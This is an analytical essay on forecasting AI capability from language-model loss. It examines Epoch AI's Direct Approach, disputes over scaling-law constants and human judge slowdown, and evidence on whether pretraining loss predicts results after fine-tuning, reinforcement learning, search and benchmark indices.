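Benchmarks eventually reach their ceilings, so forecasters who want to look further ahead need another way to decide when a loss is low enough. In 2021, Barnett extrapolated the perplexity of language models to an estimate of human-level perplexity, which he equated with the entropy of text. But if a scaling law has a floor, no amount of compute brings a model's loss all the way down to it. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore asked how close to the floor the loss has to get before an expert can't tell the model's writing from a person's. Epoch AI calls this method the Direct Approach.

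An ideal judge deciding whether a person or a model wrote a text would read it one token at a time, knowing the probability that each would write any given token next. If a person would write the next token with probability 0.02 and the model with probability 0.01, that token doubles the odds in favour of a person, which adds 0.69 nats to the judge's running total of log odds. Other tokens lower the total, but it rises on average if a person wrote the text.

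The average drift per token is the divergence between human text and the model's predictions, which equals the loss minus the entropy of the text. If the scaling law's irreducible loss equals that entropy, the divergence is the reducible loss.

Suppose the judge starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence in either direction. This means odds of 9 to 1, or a running total of 2.20 nats, since ln 9 = 2.20. The judge will be right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time, so the average total at the end, counted in the right direction, is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76. Dividing by the drift gives the length of text the judge needs:

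tokens needed ≈ 1.76 × s / reducible loss

Here s is the judge's slowdown, which is 1 for an ideal judge. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.247 nats under the 2022 constants, so an ideal judge needs about 7 tokens to identify the model. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that human experts, who don't know the exact probabilities, gather evidence the same way but slower by a constant factor. A judge who is 50 times slower needs about 360 tokens, or roughly 300 words.

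Epoch AI makes its forecast by starting with a length of text and working back to the training compute required. It chose scientific research as a task whose automation would probably be transformative and estimated that an average paper has 5,600 tokens. The reducible loss has to fall to 0.016 nats, about a sixteenth of Chinchilla's, for a judge with a slowdown of 50 to need the whole paper. With the 2022 constants, reaching that loss takes about 3 × 10³¹ operations, about 50 million times Chinchilla's training compute.

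Barnett and Besiroglu present such figures as an upper bound, because a model can be good at a task without doing it the way people do. A Go program can play far better than any human, yet its moves make it easy to tell apart from a human player. Imitating human scientists perfectly may likewise be much harder than doing useful science. *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024), by the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that AI might transform society through work other than science.

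Epoch AI wanted a central estimate rather than a bound, so it used judgement to lower the requirements. It multiplied each requirement's distance above 10²⁵ operations, measured in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. A requirement of 10³² operations, seven orders above that point, becomes 10³⁰. The choice of 5/7 does not follow from the scaling law. Epoch AI also calls the bound "soft", since the true requirement could be higher if any of the bound's assumptions fails.

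### Does a convincing paper show competence?

Barnett and Besiroglu base their forecast on the principle that a model is competent if its text can't be distinguished from human writing. They reason that an ideal judge could use any weakness that mattered to identify the model. This argument is persuasive for text that no judge could identify as the model's, but the forecast requires only text that a slow judge fails to identify.

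With a slowdown of 50, the judge reaches 90% confidence only after the evidence against the model adds up to 88 nats. A blunder that the model is 1,000 times as likely to make as a human expert contributes 6.9 nats. By the formula, a paper could contain a dozen such blunders and still pass, even though one of them might ruin its conclusion. A real referee would probably put more weight on a fatal error than on an odd word choice, which a single constant slowdown doesn't capture.

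Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, objects to the slowdown for a related reason. People who knew they reacted too slowly to evidence could correct for it, so he expects they also make errors, sometimes taking evidence for one side as evidence for the other. He points out that a model's output might usually be nearly perfect but occasionally contain an obvious giveaway, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. Such a giveaway would push the judge's confidence far past 90% at once, whereas the derivation assumes it ends close to the threshold. Sempere still considers the approach elegant and recommends publishing it.

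Readers who discussed the method online in 2023 raised a different worry about science. They argued that a valuable paper goes beyond earlier papers, so a model that imitates the existing literature might only rearrange existing findings. Barnett answered that he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long stretches of text, and that language models could already write things that were not in their training data, such as new poems.

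Others pointed out that science requires observing the world as well as writing about it, and Barnett agreed. He said he was mainly trying to predict when language models would reason as well as people over long texts, and that economic effects might come later. His reply answers the objection but narrows the claim. The forecast's dates are for transformative AI, so they now also depend on good reasoning leading to changes in the economy.

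A paper's length may also be a poor guide to the length of the reasoning behind it. One reader gave the example of equations that describe nature, which are often very short even though finding them requires keeping a lot in mind. Barnett and Besiroglu treat the required length as highly uncertain. When they averaged the guesses of Epoch AI staff, the 15th and 85th percentiles were about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens.

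### Is the floor really the entropy of human text?

The derivation equates the fitted constant E with the entropy of human text. Sempere calls E a "dangling parameter" because one can estimate it only by fitting the other constants at the same time. A reader of the 2023 discussion argued that E is just the lowest loss that one design and training method could reach on one dataset. Barnett accepted this description but replied that E should approach the true entropy if the range of possible models is wide enough. He doubted that E would fully reach it, since models can use only a limited amount of earlier text.

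Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, compared Chinchilla's E of 1.69 nats per token with other estimates of the entropy of English. He converted it to 0.54 bits per character, assuming 4.5 characters per token. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. The best compression program on a standard Wikipedia extract shrinks it by a factor of 9.35, so the text's entropy is at most 0.86 bits per character. Most estimates are around 0.8, and Liu calls the Chinchilla figure an outlier.

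But that comparison is weak evidence. The same conversion turns Chinchilla's own loss of 1.94 nats per token into 0.62 bits per character. A model's average loss can't be lower than the entropy of the text, so 0.62 would be impossible if the entropy of Chinchilla's test text were 0.8 bits per character. Either that text differs from the one behind the 0.8 figure, or 4.5 characters per token is wrong for Chinchilla. Liu notes that the match between tokenizer and dataset matters a great deal.

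The refit of the Chinchilla formula is a better test because it uses the same training runs. Besiroglu, Barnett and colleagues published it a year after the Direct Approach, so both inventors of that method helped to revise its main input. They had good reason to prefer their new constants. At Chinchilla's scale, the original formula implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit gives about 20, which matches the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues had used and supported with two other methods. Confidence intervals as narrow as the original ones would also have required more than 600,000 training runs, and there had probably been fewer than 500.

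The refit gives Chinchilla a lower reducible loss, 0.16 nats, so a judge with a slowdown of 50 needs about 560 tokens to identify the model instead of 360. The difference grows as the forecast loss approaches the floor. The table shows how the compute needed for a paper that passes depends on the constants, the slowdown and the length.

| Constants | Slowdown | Length (tokens) | Reducible loss needed (nats) | Compute (operations) |
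|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 50 | 5,600 | 0.016 | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 2024 | 50 | 5,600 | 0.016 | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 2022 | 50 | 11,200 | 0.008 | 3 × 10³³ |
| 2022 | 10 | 5,600 | 0.003 | 1 × 10³⁶ |

The 2024 constants cut the compute by a factor of about 130. Rounding explains a small part of this, since the unrounded constants from 2022 give 1.7 × 10³¹ operations. The rest comes from a better fit to essentially the same data. According to a machine-written summary posted with Convergence Analysis' article, correcting the constants moves the dates in Epoch AI's model earlier, as one would expect.

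Even the refit doesn't estimate the floor precisely enough for the forecast, which requires a model within 0.016 nats of it. The standard error on the floor is 0.03 nats, so a forecaster using the best available fit can't tell whether a given loss is close enough to the entropy of text to satisfy the formula. The largest runs in the refit's data were also many orders of magnitude smaller than the ones the forecast describes.

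### How slow is a human judge?

The slowdown has an even larger effect than the constants. Under the 2022 formula, the required compute rises with roughly the 6.5th power of the reduction in reducible loss. If a judge needs half as much text to reach the same confidence, the developer must therefore use about 90 times the compute. Epoch AI's guesses for the slowdown range from about 10 at the 15th percentile to 290 at the 85th, with a median of 53. Across that range, the required compute varies by more than nine orders of magnitude.

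Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the slowdown with volunteers who uncover a text word by word and stop once they are 90% sure who wrote it. They would earn rewards for speed and for being right about 90% of the time. Comparing them with an ideal judge would give the slowdown, and repeating the test on different kinds of text would show whether it is constant. Liu doubted the comparison would be straightforward, because nobody can say exactly how likely a person is to write a phrase that has never appeared in the collection. He suggested using two language models instead, because the probabilities of both are known.

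Liu also roughly estimated the slowdown from a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was human. They were right 60 to 70% of the time after reading what he counted as 30 to 50 tokens, which corresponds to 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. An ideal judge should get 0.14 nats per token from GPT-4, given its estimated compute, so Liu put the slowdown, the ratio of these two rates, at between 5 and 14.

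His estimate is far below Epoch AI's median, but the game differed from the forecast in several ways. The players were members of the public rather than trained experts, and they could ask questions, which should make a machine easier to catch. They also faced several chatbots, all finished products instructed to play a part. GPT-4's pretraining loss, which is itself only inferred, may be a poor predictor of how such a product writes.

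Liu calculated that, with a slowdown of 10, GPT-4's text would pass as human for about 150 words. A scientific paper of 4,000 words is 27 times as long and would take 2 billion times as much compute. If GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, that compute would cost about 200 years of world output. Liu concluded that the first human-level AI would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT and would need better data, better designs or something else besides scale. His calculation holds prices and algorithms at their 2023 level, whereas Epoch AI assumes that both improve, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Still, the difference between them shows that the formula can't give a reliable forecast until someone measures the slowdown properly.

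### People are poor at predicting tokens

By 2022, language models had already passed a simpler milestone that a forecaster might use, matching people's loss at next-token prediction. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with language models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. People did worse than even small models such as GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, both at picking the most likely token and in perplexity.

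Those models were far worse than people at almost any job, so human-level loss doesn't mean human-level ability. Some of the gap between loss and ability may come from the models' knowledge. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that a language model stores more general knowledge than any person, which helps it guess names and dates. It also notes that a model could predict tokens better than people and still plan poorly.

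One reader used the same point against the Direct Approach, asking why a loss should indicate human-level reasoning when models already predict better than people. Barnett replied that his method concerns whether a person can tell a long piece of model writing from human writing, and has almost nothing to do with how well people predict tokens. These are different skills; a chemist, for example, can write a good paper without being able to guess the wording of anyone else's.

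His reply is sound, and it helps explain why the method gives such large numbers. To approach the entropy of text, a model has to predict the habits of every kind of writer in the collection, which no person can do. Much of the compute in the forecast may therefore go towards a skill that scientific work doesn't require.

### Does web text stand for scientific work?

The forecast uses a scaling law for internet text to predict AI's ability to do research. Barnett acknowledged that he had no scaling data for scientific text and said he cared more about the method than about its results so far. The lack of such data is a serious gap, because later experiments showed that changing the training data substantially shifts the relationship between loss and ability.

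A reader suggested one way a forecast based on loss could go wrong. Developers have probably already trained their models on most of the scientific papers they can get. If they add more text unrelated to science, the average loss may keep falling while scientific ability stays the same.

The derivation also assumes that language is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that the statistics of text don't change over time and that one long enough sample shows all of them. This lets Barnett and Besiroglu apply a single average divergence to any long text. Sempere accepted the assumption as an approximation but wondered whether it fails for texts that report new discoveries, because they contain something no earlier sample did. A reader in the online discussion thought the assumption probably makes the forecast dates too early, because text depends on events in the world that the model never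 observes.

### The dates, and what moves them

Epoch AI turned a compute requirement into a date by combining it with projections of training spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. It ran many simulations with different values and recorded when the available compute, adjusted for better algorithms, exceeded the requirement. It also reduced the probability it assigned to requirements near or below 10²⁵ operations, because developers had already trained models at that scale without transforming the economy. Barnett's first version lacked this correction and gave a roughly 12% probability that transformative AI already existed.

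With the 2023 default inputs, the median arrival date was 2036. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute then replaced some of those inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions, and 89 experts, about a third of whom worked on neither AI nor catastrophic risks.

| | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
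|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Median year of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Forecasters' own probability by 2070 | | 3.75% | 16% |

The growth in spending had the largest effect, followed by algorithmic progress. The superforecasters also put current spending at $35 million instead of $60 million. The participants finished forecasting in October 2022, before some of the research Epoch AI relied on came out. The ranges are also not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's are narrower intervals.

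Hadshar left the scaling law, the slowdown and the required length unchanged, so the 29-year difference between 2036 and 2065 has nothing to do with loss. The last two rows show a deeper disagreement. The organisers asked the superforecasters directly how likely transformative AI was by 2070, defining it as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. The median answer was 3.75%, while the model gave 53% with the superforecasters' own inputs. Most of that gap must come from the stricter definition or from doubts about the rest of the model, including the step from low loss to economic transformation.

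The default date has moved too. Convergence Analysis reported a median of 2033 in May 2024, and Epoch AI's page now gives 2029, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and 90% by 2084. Its list of revisions includes new estimates for spending and algorithmic progress, a corrected software error and a different treatment of simulations that run past 2100. None of these revisions changed the scaling law. The page also gives the Chinchilla constant A as 306 instead of 406, perhaps by mistake. Using 306 would cut the compute requirement by more than half, which is a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

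Long-range forecasts built on loss have little track record so far. The economy was not transformed by the end of 2025, but that is weak evidence against a forecast that gave it a 10% chance. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested quicker tests, such as using the method to estimate the compute needed for human-level chess or Go and comparing the estimate with the compute developers used. A close match would support the general approach, but it would not show how slow human judges of scientific writing are.

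Epoch AI switched off the interactive version of its model in March 2024 but left the code available. Loss-based estimates can still be one input to larger models. For instance, Tom Davidson's model of how AI could speed up its own development starts from a compute requirement, which can come from any source. A reader who entered 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ operations, near the ends of Barnett's central range, got dates from 2029 to 2044. Other forecasters have dropped loss and instead extrapolate the length of the tasks that finished systems can complete.

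## Does pretraining loss still say much about finished AI systems?

Pretraining loss is still a useful guide to how capable finished systems are if their base models differ only in size or length of training and go through the same post-training. It is less reliable when developers have changed other training settings or trained a small model for a very long time. It also doesn't measure abilities that developers add after pretraining.

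### What developers add to a base model

Base models usually go through two further kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to predict example responses, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. The model might earn a reward for a correct final answer or a program that passes its tests.

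Two more additions come when people use the system. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make several attempts. It can also use tools, for example to search the web or run code.

| Addition | Effect on the pretraining loss curve | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | None, because pretraining is over, though loss on web text may rise afterwards | Teaches the model to follow instructions, but can weaken other abilities |
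| Reinforcement learning | None, for the same reason | Makes right answers more likely, mainly on tasks like those in training |
| Longer reasoning or more attempts | None, because the parameters don't change | Helps with problems the model rarely solves at once |
| Search and other tools | None, because the parameters don't change | Provides facts and calculations that the model can't produce reliably itself |

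Extra attempts alone can greatly raise a model's success rate, even though its pretraining loss stays the same. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. The extra attempts help only if something, such as a set of program tests, can pick out the right answer.

Scaling laws for pretraining also leave out the compute used for reinforcement learning. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put this compute at 3.75% of pretraining compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. They also note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on its predecessor, o1.

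### When a lower loss gives a worse fine-tuned model

Some experiments have directly tested whether the base model with the lowest loss is the best one to fine-tune. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, the setting that keeps a model's parameters small. They then fine-tuned each model on a task and tested it on that task.

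The table shows three versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, each trained on 140 tokens per parameter. The last column is based on average results over six reasoning tasks, including mathematics and medical questions.

| Weight decay | Pretraining loss (nats) | Rank after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the usual setting) | 2.61 | Third |
| 0.3 | 2.62 | First |
| 1.0 | 2.71 | Second |

Under the 2022 Chinchilla constants, a model of this size would need nearly three times the compute to lower its loss by 0.1 nats, the difference between 2.71 and 2.61. A developer who chose the version with the lowest loss would have picked the one that fine-tuned worst.

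Han and colleagues compared five groups of models. In four of them, the weight decay that gave the best fine-tuned results was higher than the one that gave the lowest loss. In the fifth group, the 4-billion-parameter models, the two were the same. Models with lower loss still tended to get better results, but no group had more than ten models, so they treat those correlations as suggestive.

One possible explanation is that weight decay makes a model's internal representations more useful. Han and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify the topic or sentiment of a text more accurately from the internal values of models with higher weight decay. This fits the 2022 finding by Liu and colleagues that networks with equal loss can have representations of different quality. Han and colleagues also found less overfitting to the training text with higher weight decay, but they did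 not establish which of these effects matters.

The experiment is a good reason not to choose training settings by loss alone. It is weaker evidence about leading systems because each model was fine-tuned for a single task, while a product has to handle many. Han and colleagues say that in very large models with long training runs, the benefit of a lower loss may outweigh the benefit of weight decay.

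Training for longer can cause a similar reversal. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on conversations with an assistant. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It also did worse on several general benchmarks. Its results roughly matched those of a checkpoint trained on half as much text.

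Springer and colleagues attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to parameter changes the longer they train. They trained small models, added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, and measured how much the perplexity on web text increased. The same noise increased perplexity more in models that had trained longer, and so did fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's loss on web text is 2.50 nats, that doubling its training text lowers this to 2.45, and that doubling it again lowers it to 2.43. If the same fine-tuning raises the three models' losses by 0.04, 0.06 and 0.11 nats respectively, they end up at 2.54, 2.51 and 2.54. The second doubling lowers the base model's loss but raises the fine-tuned model's.

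The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger model may not have trained long enough. Some developers do train small models for very long. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Springer and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so their result applies mainly to fine-tuning.

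### Choosing a checkpoint for post-training

Developers face a version of this problem when they decide which checkpoint to post-train. *No Second Run* (2026), a developer's report on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, compares the scores of 23 checkpoints before and after light fine-tuning. Between 4.1 trillion and 7 trillion training tokens, the average base score stayed near 61, but the average after fine-tuning rose from 65.3 to 66.8. Someone watching only the base scores might have stopped training too early.

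The rankings before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.80 among 13 earlier checkpoints and only 0.44 among 10 later ones. Noise may explain much of the lower figure, because the later checkpoints' base scores were all within about 1.2 points of each other and the developer fine-tuned each checkpoint only once. The report also compares benchmark scores rather than losses. If the loss kept falling while the base scores barely changed, it may have predicted the rankings after fine-tuning better than those scores did.

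*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gives another example in which more pretraining did not help. After post-training on mathematics, a checkpoint with 4.5 trillion tokens of pretraining scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while one with 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so chance could account for part of the gap.

Scores after supervised fine-tuning can mislead too. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which these scores did not reliably predict results after reinforcement learning. Loss on held-out examples and the share of problems the model solved at least once in many attempts (pass@k, where k is the number of attempts) were better predictors. So loss can still help a developer choose a model for reinforcement learning.

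A developer can use an existing post-trained version of a base model to predict which problems a new post-training run on that model will fix. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tested this on two base models. The existing version's gains on each problem correlated with the new run's gains at 0.37 for one base model and 0.28 for the other, compared with 0.28 and 0.16 for the best measure taken from the base model alone. These correlations are weak, so developers can't yet predict gains on individual problems with much confidence.

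### Why average loss can miss what reinforcement learning needs

Reinforcement learning can reward a good answer only if the model produces one. The base model therefore has to give good answers a reasonable probability, and its average loss may not show whether it does.

Consider two invented models that face many problems, each with one right answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.01 on every problem | 0.30 on 80% of problems, one in a million on the rest |
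| Average loss on the right answers (nats) | 4.61 | 3.73 |
| Solved on the first attempt | 1% | 24% |
| Solved within 1,000 attempts | Nearly 100% | 80% |

Model B has the lower loss and looks much better on a single attempt. But on a fifth of the problems, even 1,000 attempts by Model B would almost never produce a right answer to reward. Model A would eventually earn rewards on nearly every problem. Model B might still improve on its hard problems if what it learned from easier problems carried over.

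Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this idea precise. They draw responses from the distribution of the pretraining text, which they assume includes good answers, and check how much less likely the model makes them:

coverage profile at N = probability that p(source)/p(model) ≥ N

Here p(source) is the response's probability in the source text, and p(model) is its probability in the model. If a response has a probability of 0.1 in the source and 0.0001 in the model, the ratio p(source)/p(model) is 1,000. Loss depends on the average logarithm of this ratio, while the coverage profile shows how often the ratio is very large. A lower coverage profile is better, because it means fewer responses get far too little probability from the model.

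Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which a model makes N attempts and a reward function selects the best. They do not prove the same for reinforcement learning, where they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

A low loss does guarantee some coverage, but the guarantee is very weak for long answers. Chen and colleagues prove that

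coverage profile at N ≤ D/(ln N − 1)

where D is the divergence between source and model, added up over the whole response. Take Chinchilla's reducible loss of about 0.25 nats per token as the divergence. For an answer of 500 tokens, D is then about 124 nats. The right-hand side stays above 1, and so tells a forecaster nothing, until N reaches about 10⁵⁴ attempts.

Models do much better than this bound. Chen and colleagues prove that training on next-token prediction tends to improve coverage faster than it improves the total divergence. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence grew in proportion to answer length, but coverage did not get worse as answers got longer. However, coverage sometimes got worse during training while the divergence kept improving, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not always the best one for repeated sampling.

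Nobody can compute coverage exactly on real text, because the source's true probabilities are unknown. Pass@k is a practical substitute on problems with checkable answers. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k on mathematics problems generally did better after reinforcement learning.

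### The case that pretraining still sets the limit

There is also good evidence that pretraining loss predicts results after reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess, where they could control the training data and check every move. They pretrained models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, then trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it got every move of the solution right.

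Shen and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

score = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

L is the pretraining loss, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function f gives the score at C₀, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. The formula covers only the part of training before scores level off.

Models with lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93 at the smallest reference amount and −0.99 at the largest. Loss predicted scores less well before reinforcement learning, so in this experiment the extra training strengthened the link.

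Loss alone still could not predict the whole curve, because g increased with the number of pretraining tokens. Suppose two models have the same loss, but g is 4 percentage points for one and 6 for the other. Increasing compute a hundredfold beyond the reference amount would then add 8 points to the first model's score and 12 to the second's.

Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mainly on mathematical text. These checkpoints came from one main run, and the chess models had similar designs and learned from one kind of data. Even for base models, loss tracks capability best under such conditions. The result doesn't conflict with that of Han and colleagues, who changed a training setting. It doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Springer and colleagues either, because the mathematics model saw at most 200 tokens per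 parameter, far fewer than OLMo-1B had seen when its fine-tuned results began to decline.

The choice of pretraining data can also limit how much a model gains from later training, and average loss may not reflect this. Bansal and colleagues tried two ways to help a 1-billion-parameter model gain more from reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning increased the gain considerably. Using a model four times as large raised the scores before and after reinforcement learning but did not increase the gain. A forecaster who knew only that both changes improved the base model would have missed this difference.

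The argument for a limit would be strongest if reinforcement learning only made a base model's existing answers more likely. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found mixed evidence. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, models most often solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, which suggests a narrower range of solutions. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, success within 1,024 attempts rose instead. One model's rate went from 34% to 51%, while its first-attempt rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%.

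Cheng and colleagues also compared how one model approached problems before and after reinforcement learning. Afterward, 12.7% of its responses used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Sixteen responses are too few to show that the base model could never use those approaches. The evidence fits a looser limit, in which reinforcement learning can make rare solutions common but has difficulty with solutions that the base model almost never produces.

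### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning itself

A forecaster can also extrapolate progress during reinforcement learning directly. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate on held-out problems:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is its ceiling, C is compute, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. With invented values of R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.60, B = 1 and M = 10,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), the pass rate is 0.45 after 10,000 GPU-hours and 0.57 after 100,000.

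The curves predicted later progress well in the longest runs. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. That forecast covered only a doubling of compute, whereas forecasts of pretraining loss have covered increases by factors of thousands. Cheng and colleagues found that the reliability of such curves varied with the training data and the subject tested.

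The ceiling depends on how developers carry out reinforcement learning as well as on the base model. Khatri and colleagues raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 just by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. The base model was the same in both cases, so its pretraining loss could not have predicted the difference.

A better base model helps too. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that covers these experiments, notes that a much larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using one-sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Neither the base model nor the later training alone is enough to forecast the final score.

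The ceiling is also hard to estimate early, like the irreducible loss in pretraining. Shen and colleagues used a straight line instead of an S-shaped curve because most of their runs ended before scores began to level off.

### Search and learning to abstain

Base models often get rare facts wrong because those facts appeared too few times, or never, in their training data. Search can correct such errors without changing the model. In the earlier invented example, a model gave the opening year of a small museum a probability of about 1 in 400. With the museum's web page in its context, the same model can copy the year, and its pretraining loss stays the same.

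In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how the benefit of looking things up depends on pretraining. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. For each test question, a retrieval system found the five most relevant passages in a separate store of text and placed them before the question.

A fairly small store, with one token of text per model parameter, typically gave 91% of the largest gain observed. When the store contained text from the model's own pretraining data, the gain was 72–92% as large as with unseen text. The models had therefore already been trained on much of the useful information but could not make full use of it without the store.

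Singh and colleagues found that search raised the probability of the right answer more in smaller models with less pretraining, but raised accuracy on multiple-choice tests more in larger models with more pretraining. Accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A forecaster who looked only at the probability of the right answer could therefore wrongly expect search to improve accuracy most in small models.

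Search therefore weakens the relationship between pretraining loss and factual accuracy, but a better base model may still make better use of what it finds. The experiments used small base models and a fixed store of text. Finished systems can search the live web, rephrase a query and check several pages, so the figures may not apply to them.

Training a model to abstain when it is unsure reduces its errors without adding knowledge. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, knowing 60 of the answers and guessing the other 40. If 4 guesses are right, it gets 64 questions right and 36 wrong. After the training, it might get 58 right and 6 wrong, and decline 36. Its accuracy over all 100 questions has dropped by 6 percentage points, but its error rate has dropped by 30. Both versions come from the same base model, so they have the same pretraining loss.

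A forecast of factual accuracy therefore has to specify whether it counts right answers, wrong answers or the share of given answers that are right. How well abstention works still depends partly on the base model, because a model can decline the right questions only if its confidence is higher when its answer would be correct. Wang and colleagues found that this holds fairly well for base models on trivia, but post-training can damage calibration, so a developer has to test abstention in the finished system.

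### What forecasters measure instead

Developers of leading systems rarely publish their pretraining losses, and the figures would be hard to compare anyway because tokenizers and test text differ. So outsiders can study the link between loss and a finished system's capability only indirectly.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, both released in 2025, show why compute is a poor substitute. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 performed much better. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 on the scale of general capability described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), while GPT-5, with a high level of reasoning, scored 2.65, a difference of about one year of progress among the best models. Better post-training and longer reasoning are likely causes, but better pretraining data or methods could also have lowered GPT-5's loss despite its using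 less compute.

Epoch AI uses the same method for its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The method assumes that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the sigmoid, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link those tests.

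The index measures finished systems, so it includes the effects of post-training and reasoning. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Reasoning models arrived during the faster period, so post-training may have contributed, but the timing alone can't separate its effect from that of improvements in pretraining.

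The main weakness of the index is that, like an average over many tasks, it hides uneven abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, than its overall capability predicted. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires understanding images.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to relate to real work. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This measure broadly agrees with the capability estimates of Ho and colleagues. When they fitted a curve to part of the data and tested it on the rest, their estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons.

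Time horizons are hard to measure for the best models because METR needs tasks long enough to challenge them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was already at least 16 hours, so forecasters have little reliable data for the most capable models, where the trend matters most to them.
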